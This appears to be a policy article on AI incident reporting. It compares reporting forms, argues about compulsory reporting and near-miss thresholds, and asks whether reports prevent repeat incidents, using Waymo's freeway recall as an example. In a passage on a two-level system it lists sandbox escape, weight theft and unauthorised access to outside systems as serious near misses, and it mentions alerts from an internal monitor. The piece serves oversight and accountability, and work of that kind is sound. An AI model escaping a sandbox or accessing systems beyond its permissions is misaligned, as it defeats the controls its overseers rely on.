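Sidhu and colleagues conclude that inconsistent definitions and the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting are significant gaps. They also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. Their review compares laws, frameworks and published policies, but does not measure how often companies fail to report.

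Some seemingly small differences would make combined statistics misleading. The European Commission's draft form includes a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term. If a lender repairs a faulty model on 5 March but compensates the last rejected applicant on 5 June, either date could count as the end of the incident. Two regulators could then calculate exposure windows that differ in length by three months for the same incident.

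Incident counts are just as uncertain, because databases can define an incident differently. The seven Waymo cars that entered freeway construction on 18 May would be one incident in a database that counts causes and seven in a database that counts dangerous events. Either method is defensible, but combining their counts would produce a meaningless total.

The reporting forms also collect different information. The Commission's form focuses on details that identify the product, such as its serial number or software version. The OECD's framework covers more about how people were using the system and how independently it was acting. A proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls for detailed technical documents. Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to disagreement over what reports are for. A serial number is enough to start an investigation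 or a recall, but researchers looking for common causes need much more information.

Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a common reporting template. A shared template would help, but companies would still use it for different events unless they also agreed on which ones to report. A record can carry several sets of labels, so companies don't need to agree on one classification scheme.

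### Should reporting be compulsory?

The strongest reason to make incident reporting compulsory is that AI companies know far more about their systems than governments do, and disclosing bad news can hurt them. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose incidents attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A legal duty to report removes some of that disadvantage.

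Reporting near misses as well as serious harm would provide much earlier warnings. Suppose a fault causes serious harm once in every 200 occurrences. If companies report only serious harm, the first report comes after 200 occurrences on average, but if they also report near misses, and notice and report just 10% of all occurrences, it comes after about ten.

Other industries already study near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites aviation rules that require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules that treat near misses as data for managing risk. Aviation's approach may be hard to apply directly to AI. A near collision between aircraft is easy to recognise, but a chatbot may produce thousands of doubtful answers a day, and somebody could call any of them a near miss.

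Setting the reporting threshold too low could create a considerable burden. At the rate OpenAI disclosed in March, reporting every moderate alert from its internal monitor would mean about 2,400 reports a year from one company. Officials sorting through them would face the same alarm fatigue as the company's own reviewers.

Reports can also expose trade secrets, security weaknesses and users' private conversations. Removing names may not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking for a description of the fault first and requesting logs only if it needs them. But other companies can't fix a weakness they haven't heard about, so some details could go privately to those affected long before it is safe to publish them.

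Reporting rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company has to report only what a risk assessment reveals, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, it can reduce its obligations by doing a superficial one. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for these assessments. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests protecting companies from liability, or giving them regulatory credit, when they voluntarily disclose near misses. Liability protection would need limits, so that a company couldn't escape responsibility for a known danger by reporting it and then doing nothing.

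A two-level system would avoid much of the reporting burden. Companies would promptly send a short notice of any theft of a model's weights, escape from a sandbox or unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not it caused harm. They would report combined figures for lesser near misses every few months. Arnold and Llerena similarly recommend short first notices with details later, and periodic reports for less urgent events. SB 53 requires little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, so extending that duty to a few dozen serious near misses a year would add very little work for a large developer.

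### Does reporting prevent repeats?

The main purpose of analysing incidents is to prevent more of them, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting records does not reduce risk by itself. The studies they discuss look for common harms, likely causes and patterns in who takes responsibility, but none measures whether reporting made the same failure less common afterwards. The state laws are also too new to have produced much evidence, and New York's first summary is not due until January 2028.

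Waymo's experience shows that a formal report is not enough to prevent repeat incidents. Its cars entered a closed section of freeway again in November, about five months after the company filed a recall report and began installing new software. We can't tell from one company's history how many more such events would have happened without the recall.

A supplier could test whether sharing incident information reduces recurrences of a minor fault by warning a random half of its business customers immediately and the rest two weeks later. It would have to count recurrences from system logs, because warned customers would look harder for the fault and report it more often. If the fault recurred at 10 of 100 warned customers and 25 of 100 not yet warned, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.
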